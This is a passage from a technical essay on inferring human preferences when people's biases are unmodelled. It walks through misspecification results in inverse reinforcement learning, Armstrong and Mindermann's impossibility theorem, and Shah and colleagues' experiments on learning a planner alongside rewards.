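They also simulate how a missing bias affects the inference as evidence comes in. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task with a disutility of 1, and she leaves it until the last day. After six days, one observer, who allows for random error but no other bias, is very confident that finishing the task is worth less to Alice than the effort it takes. When she does the task after all, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the observer can now explain her behaviour only as very noisy.

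Another observer also considers hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task. This observer still doesn't know what the task is worth to her, but avoids a confident mistake on day six, when an assistant might have cancelled the task on her behalf.

### Worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues measured such effects using the simulated people they had created by altering the Bellman equation. They generated 20 random worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

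They scored the observer by log loss, −ln of the probability the observer gives the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at first, the log loss starts at ln 64 = 4.16. Learning should reduce it, but it can rise if the observer assumes the wrong planner. In the earlier example of ten evenings, the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, so the log loss is 0.69. After the ten evenings, with β = 1, the odds are about 400 to 1 against the truth and the log loss is 6.0.

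Chan and colleagues likewise found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could leave the observer worse off than making no inference at all. The choice of planner also mattered much more than which bias the person had. In one small-grid example, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality mistakes a person's short horizon for evidence that a distant reward is not much better than a nearby one.

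Part of this harm may come from the value of β, which Chan and colleagues fixed at 10 for the random worlds. Ghosal and colleagues' proofs show that when the assumed β is high, a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward function. After the ten evenings, an observer with β = 0.1 would have a log loss of 1.04, which is still worse than the 0.69 from making no inference but much better than 6.0.

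In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still inferred preferences much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing the two kinds of short-sightedness, a cut-off and a low discount factor, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results favour a list with rough entries for many kinds of bias over one with precise entries for a few.

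### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. When the observer knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except the distorted reward (loss aversion with scope insensitivity) had at least one strength at which the person revealed more than a rational person did. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism was the most informative. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

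A rational person may act the same way under many different reward functions. In the grid, one reward is worth 4 and another, closer to the start, is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes a detour around a hole to reach the 4 in both cases, so an observer can't infer the value of the smaller reward from their route. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0.

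The driving task works similarly. A simulated driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Before the observer sees any driving, its log loss is ln 4 = 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss afterwards | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

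With a horizon of 7, the driver merges whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learns almost nothing. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cares enough about speed overtakes by leaving the road. Seeing the manoeuvre should provide ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information if two of the four weights lead to overtaking, and an average of 0.562 nats if only one does. The results for horizons of 3 and 5 match these figures almost exactly.

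Chan and colleagues also tried a method that returns a single estimate of the reward. It recovered the weights almost perfectly at a horizon of 3 and poorly at 7, but its search started from the true weights, which no real observer would know. A more accurate estimate did not always lead to better driving. The estimate from the horizon of 5 was slightly less accurate than the one from 3, yet planning with it achieved 98 per cent of the best possible return, compared with 94 per cent for the estimate from 3.

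Random error can also be informative. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 upwards, and the other gives 0. A rational person takes the first whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1, 88 per cent if it is 2 and 95 per cent if it is 3. In principle, an observer can therefore work out θ from the frequency of mistakes. This can require a very long record, because mistakes occur about once in 22,000 choices when θ is 10 and once in 60,000 when it is 11.

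Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but this would work only if the robot accounted for their short-sightedness. A bias missing from the observer's list can make behaviour vary as much as short-sightedness does, but the observer will attribute the variation to the wrong cause.

### Two theorems about small errors

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of people, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct one is good enough. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's action probabilities, *p*, and the model's, *q*:

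KL = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The error in the model of the person is 0 when the model matches the person's behavior, and it grows as the person does more things to which the model assigns low probability. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

Their first theorem concerns worlds with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any record of behaviour and any positive limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whom the model fits within that limit. The recorded actions are that person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

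One of their examples shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ indicates whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). This person prefers low numbers but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny window next to 1. An observer who sees a single choice, from that window, infers that θ is near 1. If the window is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it only about 3 times in 10,000, so the KL divergence is about 0.006.

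Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. In their proof, they construct the person after the observer has the data and place the bias on exactly the recorded actions. There is no reason to expect a real bias to match the observer's sample so closely, and this person's next few choices would almost certainly be low numbers.

The second theorem is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

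The average covers the states the person actually visits. The number *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For any action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameter, has to curve downwards everywhere, and *c* is the least curvature. So if raising the parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

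The bound holds because the observer chooses the parameters that best fit the data, so they fit at least as well as the true ones. With unlimited data, their advantage in fit is at most the KL divergence, which measures how badly the assumed model fits at the true parameters. If the fit worsens quickly away from the best fit, the true parameters must be close to the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues require this condition of both the person and the assumed model. With unlimited data, it is enough for the assumed model to meet it, which an observer can check without knowing the person's biases.

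The television example shows what the bound allows. Suppose an early night is really better by 1, β is 1, and the observer considers differences in value from −1.39 to 1.39, so *c* is 0.16. The model predicts an early night 73 per cent of the time.

| Early nights | KL divergence | Largest error the theorem allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0024 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

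The theorem holds in both cases but is reassuring only in the first. A missing bias that reverses a person's choices is a large model error, and the theorem then allows the inferred preference to have the wrong sign. The theorem also bounds the squared distance, so making the model's error a hundred times smaller makes the limit on the distance only ten times smaller.

Hong and colleagues give a simple case that violates the condition. In the centre of a 3-by-3 grid, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls as θ approaches 5 and rises again after that. Someone who goes up could have a θ of 1 or 9, and a slight error in the model could make the observer choose the wrong one.

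### The Lunar Lander test

Hong and colleagues then simulated people who underestimated the chance of accidents, discounted the future too steeply or had not finished learning the task. In these simulations, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. None of the simulated people had the specially placed bias of the first theorem.

The test with real behaviour used ten people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used. The reward had one unknown parameter, the horizontal position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten people's pooled play. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong position for the pad.

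The researchers then gave the observer a series of models, each mixing near-perfect play with the imitated human play. As the share of human play rose, both the model's error and the error in the pad's position fell. There was no sign that a small model error could cause a large reward error.

This is useful evidence because nobody had specified the players' biases in advance. But every mixture contained some of the human policy that the observer was trying to model. A researcher who doesn't know about a bias has no such policy to mix in, and adding a different bias to the model might not bring it closer to the person. The players' goals were also hard to misunderstand, since the only possible goals were landing spots along a line.

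### Which errors the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test. They assume the observer has unlimited data and check whether the inferred reward function has exactly the same best policies as the true one or, in a more demanding version, ranks all policies in the same order. They consider three planners, including maximum causal entropy, in which people seek reward while keeping their choices as random as possible.

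| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the person takes the best actions most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann row also assumes that the person takes every action at least occasionally. With unlimited data and no limits on the possible rewards, the best policy under the inferred reward is to do whatever the person does most often in each state. A missing bias does not affect this policy if the person still chooses well most of the time in every state. The driver who keeps taking the old exit after moving house usually chooses wrongly at one junction, so the inferred reward makes the old exit the best choice there.

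Getting the whole ranking right is harder than identifying the favourite. Suppose someone values soup most, then salad, then chips, but finds chips tempting. They have soup on 50 per cent of days, chips on 30 and salad on 20. An observer who doesn't account for temptation correctly infers that soup is best, but wrongly ranks chips above salad. If the cafe runs out of soup, an assistant relying on that ranking will order chips.

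None of the three planners is robust to wrong transition probabilities. They aren't robust to a wrong discount factor either, except in trivial worlds where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

A small error in discounting matters most when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a person can take a sure reward of 1 now or choose one of these plans:

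| Plan | Reward now | Reward one step later | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain later | 0 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Large gain, then large loss | 9 | −8.5 | 1.35 | 0.93 |

A person with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses either plan over the sure 1, with the same probability at any given β, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which rewards they have. If the right factor is 0.95, the first plan is still better than the sure 1, but the second is worse. An observer who is wrong about the discount factor by only 0.05 can therefore recommend the wrong choice.

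In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar policies, but left the question open. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they measured how wrong the inferred reward is and concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

### Why the results differ

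The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small even when opposite behaviours are optimal under the two reward functions. If one function gives A 0.01 and B nothing, and the other gives B 0.01 and A nothing, the distance is only 0.014. If one gives A 1, the other gives A 100, and both give B nothing, the distance is 99, but A is the better choice under both.

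Skalse and Abate's measure first removes differences between reward functions that never affect how they rank policies, then rescales each function to the same size. The distance between the resulting functions is 0 if their rankings match and at most 1. This suits an observer who wants to act on the inferred reward and so cares about which actions it recommends.

The two groups also make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best. Skalse and Abate reply that this is false for most real problems, and that nobody knows when strong log-concavity holds. The table of plans shows how these two objections are connected. Moving from the first plan's rewards to the second's leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, so the fit cannot get worse. The curvature *c* in that direction is therefore zero, so the second theorem gives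 no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by letting only a few numbers vary, such as the position of the landing pad.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues prove that an error in the discount factor produces a KL divergence of at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in γ / ((1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ))

With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and factors of 0.95 and 0.9, this limit is 40. The person who had early nights only 20 per cent of the time produced a divergence of 0.61, and the observer inferred the opposite of that person's preference. The actual divergence may be far below 40, as it was in the simulations, but the theorem does not show this.

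Skalse and Abate seek guarantees for every reward function the observer considers possible, whereas Hong and colleagues' second theorem concerns the average error for one person. If a bias is unlisted, Skalse and Abate's results mean that the observer can't assume the damage will be small just because the model predicts well. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that it often will be small if the bias changes behaviour only slightly and the task allows few possible rewards. Chan and colleagues' experiments also allowed few possible rewards, at most 64. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites those experiments as evidence that better models reduce the error.

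Limiting the possible rewards can therefore make an inference safer. Skalse and Abate show that their negative result for discounting disappears if only one step can carry a reward, because the discount factor then does not affect which policy is best. They also note that if the true reward function probably belongs to some restricted set, guarantees for that set hold with the same probability. But the assumption that a person has no large gains and losses that nearly cancel is normative, and the person's behaviour at γ = 0.9 could not have shown whether it was true.

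The inferred reward may also have to work in a new environment. Suppose a commuter takes a ferry, and calm and rough crossings are equally likely. They might value a calm crossing at 4 and a rough one at 0, or the reverse. The ferry is worth 2 on average either way, so the commuter behaves the same. In a season when 90 per cent of crossings are calm, the ferry is worth 3.6 to a commuter who prefers calm crossings and 0.4 to one who prefers rough ones. If the train is worth 1, the ferry is better for the first and the train for the second, so an assistant would need to know which commuter it was serving.

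This problem arises even when the observer's model of the planner is exactly right. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard planners can guarantee the best policy once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments would magnify any small error in the reward, so they do not try to bound how well a machine would perform there. This makes their second theorem less reassuring, because a machine that acts for people will often face new environments.

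## Learning biases that nobody has listed

An observer who can't list every bias, and can't count on a missing one being harmless, might instead give a flexible model a great deal of behaviour and let it learn the planner and the reward function together. The model would then have to learn even the biases that no psychologist has named. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't work unless the observer assumes something that behaviour doesn't show.

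### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Suppose someone could have tea or coffee and always takes tea. Each row of the table gives a reward function and a planner that together produce this behaviour.

| The person | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves tea and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward |
| Hates tea and is a perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward |
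| Wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards are |

The theorem extends the last row to any behaviour and any wants. For every policy π and every reward function *r*, there is a planner *D* such that D(w, r) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let *D* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then D(w, r) = π.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much regret this ignorance can cause. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then however a machine acts for the person, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. With the drinks, the largest possible regret is 2, when the machine serves a drink worth −1 to someone who values the other at 1. A machine that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever drink the person prefers. Any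 other rule does worse for either the tea lover or the coffee lover.

### Why more observations do not help

More observations do resolve some ambiguities in IRL. If the observer knows that the tea drinker is rational, moving the tea further away will show how much they like it. Someone who walks four minutes for tea but not six values it at between four and six minutes of walking.

This stops working when the planner is unknown. Suppose coffee is at hand and worth 0, tea is worth 5, and each minute of walking has a reward of −1. A rational tea lover fetches tea if it is less than five minutes away. Another person has the opposite rewards, −5 for tea and 1 for each minute of walking, and always picks the worst option. At four minutes, fetching tea is worth −1 to this person, which is worse than coffee, so they fetch it. At six minutes, it is worth 1, so they stay. A third person wants nothing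 and follows a rule of fetching tea if it is less than five minutes away. All three behave identically at every distance, so the observer can't tell them apart by moving the tea.

An observer who assumes people are rational can explain away new observations by making the reward function more detailed. Shah gave Filan the example of someone who eats cake despite its effect on their health. Filan objected that people can care about their lifespan and still enjoy some cake, and that seeing the same person put on a seat belt would show that they care. Shah replied that an observer committed to perfect rationality would instead conclude that the person minds dying in an accident but not dying of whatever cake causes.

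### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Most people would dismiss the perfect minimiser as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot rule it out even by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do.

They measure an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Take any explanation that fits the behaviour, including the one a sensible judge would give. A programmer can convert it into the explanation by rote in three steps:

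1. Run the planner on the reward function, which gives the policy.
2. Write a planner that ignores its input and returns that policy.
3. Add a reward function that is zero everywhere.

These steps take only a few instructions, so the explanation in which the person acts by rote is never much longer than the shortest possible explanation. A similar conversion produces an explanation in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do. Another puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and a second one inside the planner to cancel it. This gives a program that is hardly longer and produces the same behaviour, but in which the person wants the opposite.

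How many instructions these steps take depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions never add more than a small number of bits, *c*. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every alternative is enormously long. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, but the designer would have to know it already. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. Changing the language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large.

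The proof also leaves a gap, because an explanation that is hardly longer can still be much less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. If the sensible explanation were the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the rote version would be a little longer and could be far less probable. To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is well above the minimum length, and they give three arguments for this.

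A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has to say how strong every bias is in every situation, including why anchoring seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It would also include information about whoever is judging what is rational, because those judgements vary. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle of risky choice, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and they haven't found one.

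These arguments show that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is long, but the behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it must also be long. A program made of a few physical laws and a starting state could probably reproduce the history of the universe, and would be shorter than a bare list of events. Similarly, if the brain computes actions from wants, the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might do the same. Whether the brain works this way is an open question in psychology, so the conjecture may be true, but the arguments for it are not strong.

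The case is better for the perfect minimiser, because a program that finds the lowest number in a list is about as short as one that finds the highest, and a list of dislikes is about as short as a list of likes. Simplicity therefore gives no clear reason to choose between a perfect minimiser and a perfect maximiser.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the explanation that a person acts by rote, since running it takes hardly longer than producing the behaviour. Requiring a simple reward function favours the same explanation, because its rewards are all zero, while requiring a simple planner favours the explanation that the person is rewarded for whatever they do. Even if the observer requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, an explanation can still combine rote behaviour in some situations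 with made-up rewards in the rest.

### Looking inside the person

A commenter called Veedrac objected that, because people are physical things, simplicity might separate a person who competently seeks a good outcome from one who seeks a bad outcome and gets everything backwards, even if it fails to separate two abstract pairs. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that having certain preferences is an interpretation that somebody else chooses to adopt, not a fact about the person.

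An example in the 2018 paper gives Veedrac's objection some support. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that both show their cards. She may want money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

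Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell the two versions apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But they would have to know which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we would watch Alice in other situations, such as one where she knew Bob's hand, but that interpreting people this way already relies on many assumptions.

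### Christiano's version

Christiano reached a similar conclusion three years earlier without a theorem. His 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, starts from a plan to build useful machines that observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps while asking questions. He thinks inferring the preferences would remain an unsolved problem even for an observer who already knew everything the user would do.

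The theorem shows that too many explanations fit the behaviour. Christiano adds that researchers can't choose between them by predictive accuracy, as they usually would, because they all predict perfectly. He also doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He expects the simple error models that work for driving from one place to another to fail for designing a city or running a company. *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, the slides for a 2019 paper by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, summarises his point as a limit on performance. A machine that treats people as noisily rational can't do better than they do, because it has no accurate model of their mistakes.

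### Which assumptions to add

The missing information has to come from normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how people define rationality, looks for these assumptions in how we judge ourselves and others. One is that stated regret is accurate, so if someone says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", the observer treats the decision as a mistake.

One extension is to ask people about their values in general, but people sometimes lie or mislead. A machine could learn from a database of labelled lies and half-truths to discount such answers. But the labels are also human answers, so this method relies on some people's statements to correct other people's.

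The essay also suggests that rationality is largely a theory of what shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is relevant to what people want to eat. To show how such judgements work, the essay compares three experiments in which something other than the product affects how much a buyer will pay:

- The buyer hears a random number beforehand.
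- The seller compliments or insults the buyer.
- The seller compliments or insults the buyer, and the whole exchange is broadcast to the world.

The essay classes the effect of the number as a bias, the effect of the broadcast exchange as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private exchange as somewhere in between. The buyer's behaviour could be the same in all three cases, so the classification depends on our ideas about what people care about. The number's effect counts as a bias because hardly anyone believes that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard.

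A reader of the essay points out how much depends on this belief. Economists often demonstrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of choices that leads someone to pay repeatedly and end up where they started. But a person who enjoyed making those choices would be paying for that enjoyment, so an observer who calls the choices irrational has to assume that people don't enjoy making them.

The essay proposes that people first pick out the emotions and the stories about themselves that they consider important. A machine would learn to recognise these, then use them to interpret what people say about their values. The essay accepts that the machine would still be learning from human answers, and that our stories about ourselves are inconsistent and vary between cultures. A machine built this way would therefore inherit one group's view of what counts as a mistake. The essay claims only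 that some ways of asking are less likely to badly mislead a machine, and it offers no experimental evidence for this.

An observer could assume less by comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who stays up watching a series on eight evenings out of ten may still say, when planning the week, that they ought to go to bed early. The gap suggests that something affects only the behavior or only the plan. The observer still has to assume that the plan is closer to what the person wants, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both equally.

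### A planner with no named biases

Shah and colleagues tried to rely only on assumptions that name no particular bias. They assumed that a person uses the same planner in sufficiently similar tasks, to rule out planners that follow a different arbitrary rule in each maze. Shah told Filan that he couldn't state this assumption formally, because a single planner could still contain a separate instruction for every maze. In practice, he and his colleagues trained one neural network for all the mazes. Networks tend towards simple rules, so this favours simple planners.

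That still doesn't exclude the perfect minimiser, who can minimise in every maze. The researchers therefore also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks.

Near-optimality is a weaker assumption than Boltzmann rationality because it allows systematic mistakes, but it still favours a reward function that makes the behaviour look sensible. An observer who assumed it and knew only about the eight evenings out of ten would conclude that the person prefers the series. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally to treating people as approximate maximisers of a reward function, since some of their values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. "Close to optimal" has no clear meaning for someone torn between such values.

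Known rewards avoid this problem but are hard to obtain. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. This holds for someone who maximises expected utility, but under the probability weighting described earlier, with *c* = 0.57, doubling a chance from 5 to 10 per cent raises its weight only from 0.14 to 0.19. The rewards that the observer treated as known would therefore be wrong for anyone with that bias.

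### The two algorithms

Both algorithms use a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation. One kind of layer averages over neighbouring squares, as the calculation does using transition probabilities, and another picks the best action. The network receives a maze and a reward function and returns the probability of each action. Its weights determine how it plans, so different weights can represent different biases.

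The network is also differentiable, which means that the researchers can calculate how a small change to its weights or to the rewards would affect the fit to the demonstrator's behaviour. They can train the network as a planner by adjusting the weights with the rewards held fixed, or infer what the demonstrator wants by adjusting the rewards with the weights held fixed.

Algorithm 1 needs some known rewards:

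1. Take 7,000 mazes in which the observer knows both the rewards and the demonstrator's policy, and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the policies.
2. Freeze the weights.
3. Take 1,000 mazes with unknown rewards, and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the policies there.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and relies on near-optimality:

1. Generate 7,000 mazes with random rewards and compute the optimal policy for each.
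2. Train the network to imitate those optimal policies.
3. Use this network to make a first estimate of the rewards in 8,000 mazes where only the demonstrator's policy is known.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator better.

In Algorithm 2, only the planner's starting point keeps it near optimality. Filan pointed out that the strength of the near-optimality assumption therefore depends on incidental settings, such as how long training lasts. He suggested penalizing movement away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control, and said he had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of.

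### What happened in the mazes

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Six made no random errors: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six were the same types with Boltzmann noise added. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Random guesses about the rewards would score about zero.

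For comparison, they trained the network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, then kept it fixed while inferring rewards. The last row of the table gives results with an exact planning calculation in place of the network.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
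| Algorithm 1, some known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2, no known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, but much of this gain comes from detecting random error, which every list of biases already includes. An observer who knew only whether a demonstrator was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann choice if so and optimal choice if not, would average 85.7 per cent, against 86.4 for Algorithm 2.

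Algorithm 1 also benefited from learning systematic biases, and clearly beat both fixed assumptions for five of the ten biased demonstrators. The gain was largest for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which it earned 98.5 and 98.8 per cent, while the network that assumed Boltzmann choice earned 77.3 and 74.5. For the two discounters without noise and the noisy myopic demonstrator, it beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by 4 to 5 points. For the other five, it did no better than the better fixed assumption. When the two noisy discounters are excluded, Algorithm 1 averaged 87.7 per cent and Algorithm 2 averaged 88.4, even though Algorithm 2 had no known rewards. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more.

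Without the near-optimal start, Algorithm 2 earned almost nothing, as expected from the impossibility theorem. Yet this version predicted the actions of all twelve demonstrators better than any other method did. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6 per cent for the full Algorithm 2. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent, barely better than choosing at random among the five possible moves, but the rewards it inferred from that demonstrator earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy. Even so, anyone choosing a method by its predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

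### Did approximation cancel the benefit?

The abstract of the 2019 paper says that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network "dwarfs" the benefit of learning the planner. The evidence is the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and Algorithm 1 earned 86.9, a loss of 11.2 points. The paper's text gives 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2, but its table lists that figure for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The joint training that the text describes earned 88.5, so the loss for Algorithm 2 is 9.6 points, not 11.9, which doesn't affect the argument.

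The claim is well supported for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner did best on all six, five of which were biased, and averaged about 9 points more than either learning algorithm. Averaged over these six, learning gained less than half a point over a network that assumed optimal choice, because Algorithm 1 gained on the two hyperbolic discounters but lost about as much on the other four.

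The results don't support the claim for noisy demonstrators. The exact planner earned less than half of the possible reward on four of the six, and only 8.7 per cent on two. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, it did worse than both learning algorithms. It failed because it wrongly assumed that demonstrators choose optimally, without noise, so these figures can't be used to measure how much reward the network's approximations lose. Measuring that loss would require an exact planner that allows for Boltzmann noise, which the table doesn't include. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the network version. That is likely, but it could improve little on the noisy discounters, where Algorithm 1 already earned almost 99 per cent of the possible reward.

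Some of the loss may be specific to this network. It ran only ten rounds of the planning calculation, which Shah thought were too few to represent optimal planning exactly. Adding one more layer to the part that processes the rewards had already improved the network noticeably. Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as such networks did.

### Stronger models of people

These early results came from a small network and simulated people. Models such as Centaur, a language model trained on psychological experiments, can now predict real people much better. Better prediction could reduce the approximation loss reported in 2019, but it doesn't affect the impossibility theorem, which already assumes that the observer predicts perfectly.

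To infer preferences, an observer needs a model that can predict what a person would do if they wanted a particular thing, such as tea. The 2019 network could do this because it took the reward function as an input. With Centaur, an observer could write different aims into the description of an experiment and see which one makes the person's choices most probable. This would be sound only if Centaur's predictions for a stated aim matched the behavior of people who really have that aim. Experiments that set participants a goal and pay them for reaching it could provide a check, because their rewards are roughly known.

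Language models have also made a new source of normative assumptions practical. Horter and colleagues use one as a judge, which has learned from human writing which answers people regard as mistakes. But they tested it only on biases that psychologists had already named, so the results provide little evidence about biases that nobody has described.

Shah had lost some of his enthusiasm by 2020. He told Filan that he mostly agreed with a defence of the Boltzmann formula, on the grounds that a model of people mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. He also said he wouldn't bet on the 2019 work mattering for making advanced AI safe. He imagined an assistant that would read, survey the people affected and check its plans with the user. It would learn much less than a fifth of what it needed by watching people do the task.

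### Known biases plus a flexible remainder

Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle course between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of the work a promising first try, and they also hoped that a few assumptions plus enough data would suffice.

One way to combine the two is to start with a planner built from known biases and add a correction that the observer learns from data. Return to the employer who enrols all staff in pension fund A, where 80 per cent of them stay. Let *d* be how much better A is than B, and let *g* be a correction that pulls people towards whichever fund is the default. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives:

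d + g = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

Any split between *d* and *g* fits equally well. If the observer applies the same penalty to large values of both, it estimates each at 0.69, but that figure reflects the penalty and not the staff.

Suppose the employer then makes B the default, and 60 per cent stay in B. This gives a second equation:

g − d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The two together give *g* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.49. The observer has found a pull towards the default that was not on the list, and has learned that people somewhat prefer A. An observer who ignored the default and pooled the two years would have found a smaller preference for A, about 0.41.

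This worked because the observer again assumed a constant planner, so that the correction applied in the same way in both years, and because the observer had recorded which fund was the default and let the correction depend on it. A correction that could take any value for each fund in each year could have absorbed the preference too. *g* counts as a bias only if the observer assumes that it isn't just the trouble of filling in the forms.

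Two recent models learn when known tendencies apply. Zhu and colleagues let the strength of three familiar departures from standard theory vary with the game, and Kim and colleagues let the depth of planning vary from moment to moment. A researcher can still see what kind of departure each model has found. But neither model would capture a bias of a different form, such as a habit at one road junction.

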